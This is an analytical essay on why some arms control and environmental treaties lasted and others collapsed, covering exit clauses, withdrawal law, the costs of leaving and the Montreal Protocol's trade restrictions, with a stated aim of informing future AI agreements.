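# Why Some Arms Control and Environmental Treaties Lasted and Others Collapsed, and What This Means for AI Agreements

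## The seven treaties and what it means for a treaty to last

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. States have used treaties to limit weapons for well over a century, and to limit pollution of the whole atmosphere since the 1980s. Some of these agreements have lasted more than sixty years. Others lost their most important members, or remained legally in force long after those members had stopped complying. Proposals for international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow from these treaties, so it matters which ones lasted and why.

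The three treaties that have held are the Antarctic Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The four that did not are the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) and the Treaty on Open Skies. "Held" is hard to define precisely, but some legal terms help.

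### Joining, leaving and checking

A party is a state that a treaty legally binds. A state usually becomes a party in two steps. Its government signs the treaty to signal that it intends to join, and later ratifies it, which is its formal consent and in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states, or certain required states, have ratified it, which can take years. Negotiators finished the Open Skies treaty in March 1992, but it needed twenty ratifications, including one from every state with a duty to accept eight or more observation flights, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Open Skies*. The twentieth arrived in November 2001. Some agreements never get the ratifications they need. In 1999 the CFE parties agreed on an updated version of their treaty, but most of them declined to ratify it while Russian troops remained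 in Moldova and Georgia.

A state withdraws from a treaty when it leaves lawfully under the treaty's terms. It must normally give notice, and it remains bound until the notice period ends. For Open Skies this period was six months, so the United States announced its withdrawal on 22 May 2020 and left on 22 November. A state that instead suspends a treaty stops performing its obligations but formally remains a party.

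Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty on 7 November 2023 and is no longer a party. The same day, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (Sullivan, 2023) announced that the United States would suspend all its CFE obligations from 7 December. The United States therefore remains a party but does not carry out the treaty. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025) states that the allies' suspension does not terminate the treaty, and that they could in principle implement it again if Russia changed its conduct.

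News reports often confuse suspending a treaty with withdrawing from it. The Kyiv Independent's *NATO suspends European conventional armed forces treaty after Russia's withdrawal* dates Russia's official exit to November 2023 but also reports that Russia "entirely withdrew" in 2015. In fact, Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative group that year, which was a further step in its suspension of the treaty.

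Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep their obligations. A state can do this remotely with its own satellites and radars, which arms-control negotiators call national technical means. It can also send inspectors, or rely on an international body to send them, which is called on-site inspection.

### What each treaty restrains

The Antarctic Treaty covers everything south of 60 degrees south latitude. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and nuclear tests there, and it freezes the territorial claims that seven states maintain. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in 1959, and it entered into force in 1961. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026) lists 58 parties, 29 of which are "consultative parties" that make the decisions.

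The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970. Most of its parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Five (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) may keep theirs for the time being, but promise to pursue disarmament and not to help others get nuclear weapons. The treaty became indefinite in 1995, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. As of December 2026, it is under more strain than its membership suggests. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in February. In September a senior Iranian security official said that Iran had not decided whether to leave the treaty and that the decision would depend on Washington's behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate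 possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that by November members of Iran's parliament were debating an exit.

The Montreal Protocol, in force since 1989, limits the production and consumption of manufactured chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that filters out ultraviolet light. Every eligible state has joined. The Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* reports 198 parties and nearly 100 controlled ozone-depleting substances. It also lists 18 hydrofluorocarbons, which the parties added in 2016 and which are greenhouse gases that do not harm ozone.

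The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to small, fixed defences against each other's long-range missiles. It ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew. The INF Treaty, in force from 1988, banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after five years of accusing Russia of violating it.

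The CFE Treaty capped the tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy non-nuclear weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe. It entered into force in 1992, and by the mid-1990s its parties had destroyed about 60,000 weapons. Russia has left, and the NATO members have suspended it.

The Open Skies Treaty limits secrecy but not weapons. Each party may fly unarmed aircraft with cameras and other sensors over any part of another party's territory, on 72 hours' notice and up to a yearly quota. The treaty has been in force since 2002, but flights over the United States and Russia have stopped because both countries withdrew.

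| Treaty | Signed | In force | Parties | Status in December 2026 | Manner of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | 1961 | 58 | In force | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 1970 | 191, or 190 without North Korea | In force; Iran debating exit | None |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 1989 | 198 | In force | None |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 1972 | 2 | Ended 2002 | US withdrawal |
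| INF Treaty | 1987 | 1988 | 2 at signing | Ended 2019 | US withdrawal, after charges of Russian violation |
| CFE Treaty | 1990 | 1992 | 22 at signing, later 30; Russia has since left | In force on paper | Russia suspended (2007) and withdrew (2023); NATO allies then suspended |
| Open Skies | 1992 | 2002 | 34 at its height, 32 after two exits | In force without the US and Russia | US withdrawal (2020), Russian withdrawal (2021) |

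### Four senses of lasting

Five of the seven treaties in the table are still in force. If lasting means remaining legally in force, only the ABM and INF treaties have failed, but few people who work on European security would say that the CFE Treaty has lasted.

Its history shows that a treaty can remain legally in force for years without compliance (parties doing what they promised). Russia suspended implementation in 2007. At the end of 2011 the NATO members, together with Moldova and Georgia, stopped implementing the treaty towards Russia, and Ukraine did the same in early 2015. Russia, which had the largest armed forces in Europe, remained a party until November 2023, sixteen years after it stopped observing the treaty. A treaty is hollowed out when it is still legally in force but is no longer observed or no longer limits what matters.

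A treaty can also end despite good compliance. Compliance with the ABM Treaty was decent until shortly before it ended. The United States gave notice that it would leave because it wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, and it did not accuse Russia of a violation.

Membership counts can mislead. Open Skies has kept 32 of its 34 parties, or 94 per cent, but the two that left were the ones whose territory the others most wanted to see. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that no remaining party can now fly over either of them, and calls the treaty's future uncertain even though the 32 have pledged to go on. The NPT's total depends on whether North Korea is included. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), counts 191 states that have joined. The Arms Control Association's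 *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives 190, or 191 with North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, though the other parties have never agreed that the way it withdrew was valid. By that count, only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are outside the treaty, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons.

That leaves continued relevance, by which I mean whether the treaty still restrains the thing that made states want it.

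The Montreal Protocol does best here. In November 2026, its Ozone Secretariat reported that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. If compliance continues, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. Its compliance record is still flawed, because instruments detect more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than the parties' reports can explain. Some of the reported figures are therefore wrong, but the discrepancy doesn't show whose. In November 2026, the parties responded by asking for more analysis and voluntary data sharing.

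Relevance is also the hardest of the four to measure, and the Antarctic Treaty shows why. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) describes how Belarus, Canada and Türkiye asked for a vote in the treaty's meetings in May 2026. All three failed, because any existing consultative party can block an applicant and the applications have become entangled with the war in Ukraine. Ferrada concludes that Antarctic cooperation is less insulated from world politics than its diplomats like to suggest. A commentary in The Strategist, an Australian security-policy journal, goes further, arguing that the system is in poor health, partly because major powers submit fewer working papers, the documents that propose new measures. The numbers support that only weakly. Russia's fell from three in 2024 to one in 2026, but the United States submitted four in 2024,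 none in 2025 and four again in 2026, and Australia's count also recovered. Quarrels over who gets a vote may slow new rules for tourism or fishing, but they have not brought military bases to the continent, and keeping those out was much of the treaty's original purpose.

### Why one exit can end a treaty

In a bilateral treaty like the ABM Treaty, each side accepts limits in exchange for the other's, so when one leaves, the other has no one left to owe anything to. The number of sides matters more than the number of countries. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia in carrying out the Soviet obligations under the INF Treaty, but the treaty still ended when the United States withdrew.

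In a multilateral treaty, one with three or more parties, each party has obligations to all the others, so the remaining parties are still bound to one another if one leaves. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number that first brought it into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. North Korea's 2003 announcement that it was withdrawing from the NPT therefore did not change the other parties' legal duties to one another.

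A treaty that stays in force may be worth little if a key state leaves. The CFE Treaty had around thirty parties but mainly balanced two blocs, and according to Sullivan's statement, the allies would not stay under limits that no longer bound Russia. The Fulcrum, an American news and opinion site, judged that Open Skies lost "most of its strategic value" once both the United States and Russia had left. Both treaties were legally multilateral but worked almost like agreements between two sides.

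All four treaties that ended or lost their substance centred on Washington and Moscow, and the exits came as relations between the two worsened or one of them lost interest in the bargain. The four cases are therefore not independent, which complicates any comparison among the seven treaties. A feature the four share may have caused their failure, or may simply have been common in Cold War security treaties.

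### Four candidate explanations

One explanation is that some treaties collapsed because they were easy to leave. Most arms control treaties contain a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If easy exit explains the collapses, the treaties that collapsed should have had looser exit clauses or shorter notice periods than those that lasted.

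Another explanation credits verification bodies. A permanent organisation with inspectors can catch cheating early and reassure honest parties that others are not exploiting their restraint. If this is right, the treaties that lasted should have had stronger inspection than those that collapsed.

A more economic approach looks at interest structures, meaning what each state gains by staying in a treaty or leaving it. Some agreements invite free-riding, in which a state benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. Others are self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep the agreement, given what the others do, without an outside enforcer. If interests determine whether a treaty lasts, it should last as long as the states able to wreck it prefer staying to leaving, whatever its terms.

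The cases suggest a fourth explanation, the ability to adapt. Montreal's parties have extended their controls from ozone-depleting chemicals to greenhouse gases, while the CFE parties negotiated an update but never brought it into force. If adaptation matters most, treaties should fail when weapons, technology or alliances change and the parties cannot amend the text to match. These explanations can overlap, and causation can also run in reverse, because states that already want a treaty to survive will find it easier to accept inspectors and agree on amendments.

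## What exit clauses say and how much they explain

The treaty texts provide a direct check on the easy-exit explanation. All seven treaties have a withdrawal clause. The clauses differ in whether a state needs particular grounds to leave, how long it must wait before it can give notice (the waiting period), how long the notice period is, and whom it must notify. Several mention a depositary, the government or official that keeps the original treaty and receives formal notices about it.

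| Treaty and article | Grounds required | Waiting period | Notice period | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, XII | An amendment approved at a review conference has failed to enter into force | 30 years before a state can call the conference, then two years for the amendment | Two years | Depositary (United States) |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, X | Extraordinary events have jeopardised the state's supreme interests, in its own judgement | None | Three months | All other parties and the UN Security Council |
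| Montreal Protocol, 19 | None | Four years after taking on the first controls | One year | Depositary (UN Secretary-General) |
| ABM Treaty, XV | As in the NPT | None | Six months | The other party |
| INF Treaty, XV | As in the NPT | None | Six months | The other party |
| CFE Treaty, XIX | As in the NPT, or another party's build-up of weapons outside the treaty's limits | None | 150 days | Depositary (Netherlands) and all other parties |
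| Open Skies, XV | None | None | Six months | A depositary (Canada or Hungary) and all other parties |

### One clause, opposite outcomes

Four of the seven treaties use the supreme-interests clause. Article X of the NPT, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, matches Article XV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) almost word for word. Both require that the extraordinary events cited for withdrawal relate to the treaty's subject and that the notice describe them. The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) repeats the ABM Treaty's wording, including the six months' notice.

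The words "if it decides" in the clause mean that no court or council has to agree that the events were extraordinary. In *Terminating Treaties*, Duke law professor Laurence Helfer (2012) points out that most exit clauses require no explanation, and that arms control treaties are the main exception. But these treaties generally let the departing state judge whether its own reasons are good enough, so all it has to do is add a few paragraphs of explanation to its withdrawal letter.

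The NPT differs from the other two in requiring notice to the Security Council and in its notice period, which is three months, though secondary accounts sometimes give six. (The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes a similar slip with the ABM Treaty: NTI places the exit clause in Article V.)

The NPT has this clause and has lasted since 1970, while two other treaties with nearly the same clause have ended, so the clause can't be enough to bring a treaty down. Short notice periods don't explain the difference either, since the NPT has the shortest of all seven treaties. The clause also doesn't explain when a country leaves, since the United States could have left the ABM Treaty on the same terms at any time from 1972 but waited until December 2001.

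The comparison is weaker evidence against the idea that exit clauses matter in combination with other factors. The same clause can do more damage in a bilateral treaty than in the NPT, because one party's withdrawal ends a bilateral treaty. Nobody knows whether the United States would have left the ABM Treaty if it had contained no exit clause. The United States would have had to persuade Russia to release it or openly break the treaty, and either might have delayed or deterred it.

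*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) is at the other extreme, because a party can barely leave it. A consultative party must first request a review conference, which has been possible since June 1991. The conference must then approve an amendment by a majority of the parties present, including a majority of the consultative parties. A state can give notice of withdrawal only if that amendment fails to enter into force within two years, which can easily happen because every consultative party has to ratify it. The state then stays bound for another two years. No party has ever requested the conference. Under the same article, if an amendment does enter into force, any non-consultative party that has not ratified it within two years counts as having withdrawn.

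The Montreal Protocol has no such obstacles. Under *Article 19*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, a party that has been under the first controls for four years may leave with a year's notice, without giving a reason. The original industrial parties have been free to give notice since 1993, and none has. This suggests that freedom to leave does not by itself make treaties collapse.

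The treaties that lasted have notice periods of three months, one year and two years, against five or six months for the four that didn't. Longer notice goes with longer life only if the NPT is excluded, and the pattern would then rest on comparing an environmental treaty and a treaty about an uninhabited continent with four arms control treaties between Cold War rivals. Here too, causation could run the other way, since states that expect to want a treaty permanently have less reason to insist on a quick exit.

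### Leaving by other routes

A state can lawfully stop performing a treaty without using the treaty's exit clause, under the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states through general practice.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bases withdrawal on consent, so a state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. Helfer explains that a state that tries to leave in some other way remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing.

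Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties that have no exit clause. A state can't leave one unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and in either case it must give twelve months' notice. The wording is a compromise between the convention's drafters. Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British jurist, wanted a general presumption against exit. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, preferred to sort treaties by type, so that states could leave alliances and trade treaties but would be bound indefinitely by disarmament treaties and special regimes for a territory. Under the compromise, what the parties meant and what the nature of the treaty implies have to be argued in each case.

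In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that the covenant did not permit withdrawal. The UN Secretary-General said North Korea needed the consent of every other party, and Denmark refused in writing. North Korea apparently accepted this, since it filed an overdue report under the covenant in 2000. The case suggests that the lack of an exit clause can keep a state legally bound, though filing a report does not show that the state respects civil and political rights.

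Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a bilateral treaty, the injured party may end or suspend the treaty. In a multilateral one, the other parties must agree unanimously to expel the violator or end the treaty. A state acting alone may only suspend the treaty, either towards the violator, if the breach has specially affected that state, or towards everyone, if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. The drafters wrote that last rule with disarmament in mind, because a state that has given up a weapon is exposed as soon as any rival builds it.

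Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach produced. Courts read the article narrowly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes a general reluctance in international law to accept such excuses, and contrasts them with exit clauses, which let a state leave without anyone's approval.

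These rules can let a state stop complying with a treaty immediately instead of waiting for the notice period to end. The United States gave notice under the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed six months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the United States also suspended its participation on the day it gave notice, and that Russia followed. The United States justified its suspension on the legal ground that Russia was in material breach. In 2023, it relied on changed circumstances to suspend the CFE Treaty, arguing that Russia's withdrawal and its war on Ukraine had transformed the bargain.

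### Insurance and opportunism

The default rules would often make a treaty harder to leave than an exit clause does. Helfer argues that states write exit clauses anyway because they work like insurance. Negotiators don't know how other governments will behave, how technology will change or who will win the next election. A government takes less risk by joining a treaty if it can leave when the treaty turns out badly, so exit clauses should lead more states to join and to accept deeper commitments. They may also lead a state that no longer wants to comply to withdraw openly and lawfully instead of cheating in secret.

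The argument for making exit hard is that a state could otherwise ratify a treaty, leave as soon as compliance became burdensome, and then legally do what the treaty forbade. Even if no state does this, the possibility discourages others from investing in compliance. A government will hesitate to close factories or scrap missiles if its partners can leave within three months.

Negotiators can try to satisfy both concerns by allowing exit but making it slow. A notice period removes surprise, and a state that leaves remains responsible for any breach it committed while bound. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found that 60 per cent of 142 sampled agreements contained an exit clause, and that notice periods tended to be longer where each party could gain by defecting while others cooperated. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016), using a different sample, puts the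 share with withdrawal clauses at 70 per cent. Only about 6 per cent had no withdrawal clause, no fixed duration and no escape clause (a right to set aside particular duties for a time while remaining a party). Koremenos concludes that the details of such clauses serve to prevent opportunism.

Koremenos finds that waiting periods for withdrawal tend to be longer where governments face a commitment problem, such as the fear that a later government at home will reverse course. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, required three years' membership before a country could give notice, and a year's notice after that. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit did not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. Huikuri (2023) calculates that the country was out for only 107 days before President Biden brought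 it back, and argues that the exit terms largely muted the effect of the withdrawal.

The Paris Agreement's waiting period gave less protection than it seemed to. Even in 2017, the United States could have left faster by withdrawing from the parent climate convention of 1992, whose own waiting period had expired long before. Helfer's (2019) *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* notes that a state that leaves the convention also leaves the Paris Agreement. (The ozone treaties have the same rule, set out in UNEP's *Article 19* of the 1985 ozone convention.) When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he gave notice again, and this time the United States was out after one year, because the Paris waiting period runs from entry into force and so could delay withdrawal only once.

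Arms control fits the theory badly. Its enforcement problems are as severe as any, yet the NPT requires only three months' notice, while Helfer finds that twelve or six months is most common across treaties generally. More than half of the security agreements in Koremenos and Nau's sample had no exit clause. A likely reason for short notice is that a quick exit protects honest states as well as opportunists. If a rival is secretly building a forbidden weapon, a long notice period keeps the compliant state bound by the ban.

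Evidence on whether exit clauses encourage states to join comes mostly from environmental treaties. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 agreements and their membership, mainly between 2004 and 2014. Their statistical model of the network linking states to the treaties they sign accounts for how one decision influences others. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods. This supports slowing exit down, since it suggests that governments value the assurance that others can't leave abruptly. However, such agreements were rare, so the finding rests on a small part of the sample.

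States were also more likely to sign if they had often signed treaties with the same type of clause before. Peacock and colleagues suspect that the officials who advise on treaties prefer wording they know, partly because approving it again vindicates their earlier advice. If so, some exit clauses are copied out of habit, which fits poorly with Koremenos's view that states design them carefully. The supreme-interests clause could be one of these, since it appears with little change in the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, the NPT, the ABM Treaty and their successors. A clause that attracts signatures also doesn't necessarily help a treaty survive thirty years later.

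### New START and the fixed term

Some treaties end without any state withdrawing, because their term runs out. In a sample of 146 treaties that Helfer cites, two-thirds had a limited duration. A fixed-term treaty expires unless the parties act to keep it, whereas a state that wants to leave an indefinite treaty has to announce its withdrawal.

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and ran for ten years, with an option to extend it by up to five. The two governments agreed to the full five years in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. That used up the option, so keeping the limits in legal force any longer would have required a new agreement.

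In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended New START. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Russia could have used that clause, but the treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it ended its data exchanges and refused inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. The United States then withheld its own data. For the treaty's last three years, both sides apparently stayed within the limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as the treaty intended.

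In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for another year after its expiry if the United States did the same. The governments did not turn this into a binding agreement, and the treaty expired on schedule. President Trump responded by calling for a new, modernised treaty instead of an extension. The expiry ended the last treaty limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals without either government having to take the blame for withdrawing.

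The NPT shows that a treaty with a fixed term can last. It also had an initial term, and after twenty-five years a conference had to decide how long it would continue. Article X let a majority of the parties decide for all of them, so no single government could end the treaty by refusing to extend it, and the 1995 conference made it indefinite. Replacing New START required both the United States and Russia to agree, and they had not agreed on a new text by the time it expired in 2026.

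### Who may withdraw under American law

International law requires only that a state give proper notice, but each country's own law determines which officials may decide to give it. The American rules matter here because the United States left three of the seven treaties.

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to consent before the president can ratify a treaty, but it has no rule on leaving one. In 1979 members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, with no majority agreeing on the reason. A federal court also dismissed a suit that 32 members of the House of Representatives brought over the ABM withdrawal in 2002. Neither ruling held that the president has the power to withdraw without Congress, but after both dismissals a court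 is unlikely to stop a president who does.

In December 2019, Congress tried to slow any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty by passing a defence law that required the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving notice under the treaty. The administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and Justice Department lawyers later concluded that the requirement interfered unconstitutionally with the president's control of diplomacy. No court ruled on the question before the exit took effect. Congress was stricter about NATO in December 2023, when it prohibited the president from leaving the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It is uncertain whether the courts would enforce that prohibition.

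Public opinion offers little more protection against withdrawal. The Fletcher Forum's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports a survey experiment that gave groups of respondents different information about the Open Skies Treaty before asking whether the United States should leave. On average across the groups, 74.5 per cent of Democrats opposed withdrawal and 67.7 per cent of Republicans supported it. Joining a treaty takes broad agreement between the parties in the Senate, but a president may be able to leave with the backing of only one. In practice, an election can therefore be enough to make an exit clause usable, even if negotiators wrote it for extraordinary events.

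### What leaving costs

States seldom leave treaties. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) compiled the ratifications and withdrawals recorded in the United Nations Treaty Series for 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. There were 74,255 ratifications and only 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left while others stayed, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. Schmidt wanted to find out whether the remaining states then cooperate less with the one that left.

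Schmidt used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change among the departing state's fellow parties with the change among similar states outside the treaty over the same period. The measure was the number of treaties each state ratified per year, counting only those the departing state had already joined. A simple before-and-after count would not answer the question, because a state that leaves one treaty may be losing interest in cooperation generally.

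In an invented example from the paper, the treaty's other parties join an average of 1.5 treaties with the departing state before it leaves and 0.5 afterwards, a fall of 1. For states outside the treaty, the average falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. This second fall represents what would have happened anyway, so subtracting it from the first gives the estimated effect of leaving, a fall of 0.5 treaties.

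For the main estimate, Schmidt used only the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, since one departure can trigger others. Schmidt also matched the treaty's other members to non-members with similar trade, military capability, political systems and past cooperation with the departing state. Over the seven years from the exit, the other members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the departing state than the comparison implied they would have without the exit. For an average treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368.

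The two groups had been on similar paths before the exits, as the design requires. When Schmidt reran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier, no drop appeared, so deteriorating relations before the exit probably don't explain the result. Outsiders did not change their behaviour, which counts against the common view that leaving a treaty damages a state's reputation everywhere and suggests that only the partners it left resent the exit. Exits by major powers had larger effects, and exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

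Treaties often survive a member's withdrawal. In a later article, Schmidt finds that withdrawal pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty but makes reform harder elsewhere. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) find that withdrawals in general don't cause international organisations to end, though the departure of a founding member can hasten the end.

These findings are hard to apply to the ABM and INF treaties because Schmidt excluded bilateral agreements. UN records often don't show which government ended a bilateral treaty, and either could be responsible if cooperation falls afterwards. A bilateral treaty also has no group of remaining members to compare with outsiders. Only nine of the 222 multilateral exits were from security treaties, and the data end in 2010, before the American exit from Open Skies. The data also exclude cases where a state stops complying without formally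 withdrawing, as Russia did with the CFE Treaty in 2007.

The ABM withdrawal doesn't obviously fit the average. The United States gave notice to Russia and three other former Soviet republics on 13 December 2001, and left on 13 June 2002. Within days it broke ground in Alaska on a missile defence site that the treaty had banned, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a summary by Atomic Archive. Yet three weeks before the exit took effect, the United States and Russia had signed a new treaty to reduce their deployed nuclear warheads. And even if leaving had lost the United States a few dozen later ratifications, an administration set on building missile defences seems very unlikely to have stayed for their sake.

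## Making it costlier to stay out than to join: the Montreal Protocol

A country can easily leave the Montreal Protocol, but it would then become a non-party, and the treaty restricts trade with non-parties in the chemicals it controls. The same restriction gave countries outside the treaty a reason to join.

The chemicals were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole. A tonne of CFCs does much the same damage wherever it escapes, so a country benefits from other countries' cuts even if it makes none itself, which invites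 free-riding.

### Why a treaty without penalties stays small

The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that a treaty no outside authority can enforce can achieve little when many countries share the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives a version of the argument that needs only arithmetic.

Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of 3.5, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. A country's own cut therefore leaves it 2.5 worse off, whatever the others do. If nobody cuts, everyone gets zero. If all 100 cut, each gets 100 − 3.5 = 96.5, but any one country could do better by stopping, since it would still receive 99 from the others' cuts.

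When the countries negotiate a treaty, each first decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to cut, based on what is best for the group, while outsiders decide separately and never cut. Barrett assumes that members keep their promises, so the only difficulty is getting countries to join.

Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by cutting, so they don't cut, but four would each get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so they do. None of the four wants to leave, because the remaining three would stop cutting and the leaver's payoff would drop from 0.5 to zero. An outsider doesn't want to join either, because it already gets 4 without cutting and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a fifth member. For the same reason, a treaty that started with five or more members would lose members until four were left.

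The treaty has four members because four is the smallest whole number above 3.5, the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to one country. The members gain 2 between them and the 96 free-riders gain 384. The total of 386 is 4 per cent of the 9,650 the world would gain if every country cut.

More countries join the treaty if cutting becomes more expensive. At a cost of 99.5, all 100 countries would join, because the agreement would collapse if even one stayed out, but each would gain only 0.5. Members hold the coalition together by threatening to stop cutting if one leaves, and they will carry out that threat only if they have little to lose by stopping. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can get the whole world to cooperate only when the total gains are small.

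The number of countries that a model predicts will join depends on its assumptions. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) shows that a standard model allows at most three members when countries choose how much to cut and each further cut costs more than the last. The paper also finds that larger coalitions can form if countries invest in technology and can choose how long their agreement lasts. Even so, the basic models predict treaties far smaller than the Montreal Protocol.

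### What trade restrictions change

Suppose every member now restricts trade with every outsider, and each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.05. Joining still costs a country 2.5 on balance, and staying out costs the same when there are 50 members.

| Other countries that have joined and cut | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, no restrictions | Payoff from staying out, with restrictions |
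|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 20 | 19 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 75 | 72.5 | 75 | 71.25 |
| 99 | 96.5 | 99 | 94.05 |

When 50 other countries are members, a country does equally well by joining or staying out. With more than 50, every country does better by joining, and the advantage grows with each new member. With fewer than 50, outsiders prefer to stay out, so the treaty can get stuck with very few members even though all 100 countries would be better off if they all joined.

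Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, propose getting past this tipping point with a minimum participation rule. In the example, the treaty would take effect only once 51 countries had ratified it. A country could ratify early without risk because it would have no obligations until enough others had joined, at which point the rest would want to join too.

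The example assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. If each outsider's countermeasures reduce a member's payoff by 0.05, the tipping point is 74.5 under Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, so a country would join only once 75 others had. Full membership is still stable, but much harder to reach.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the participation rule on students in Germany, who played for money in groups of five. Groups could keep trade separate from contributions to a common good, or link the two so that contributors and non-contributors penalised each other. In some groups, a single player could impose the link. In others, the link needed three or four votes out of five, the same number as the tipping point, and those who voted for it then had to contribute.

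When trade was worth a lot, 19 of 20 groups tried the link under each rule. Fifteen of them coordinated well when one player could impose it, and almost all did under the voting rule. When trade was worth little, all 20 groups tried the link under the one-player rule, but fewer than half succeeded. Under the voting rule, three-quarters tried it and succeeded. Groups of five students are weak evidence about how 198 governments would behave, but the results suggest that a threat of trade penalties can fail if nothing assures countries that enough others will join.

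### The treaty's version

The Protocol's negotiators finished in 1987, before Barrett had published any of this, so his model is an after-the-fact explanation of their work. Still, the parts of the Protocol match the model well.

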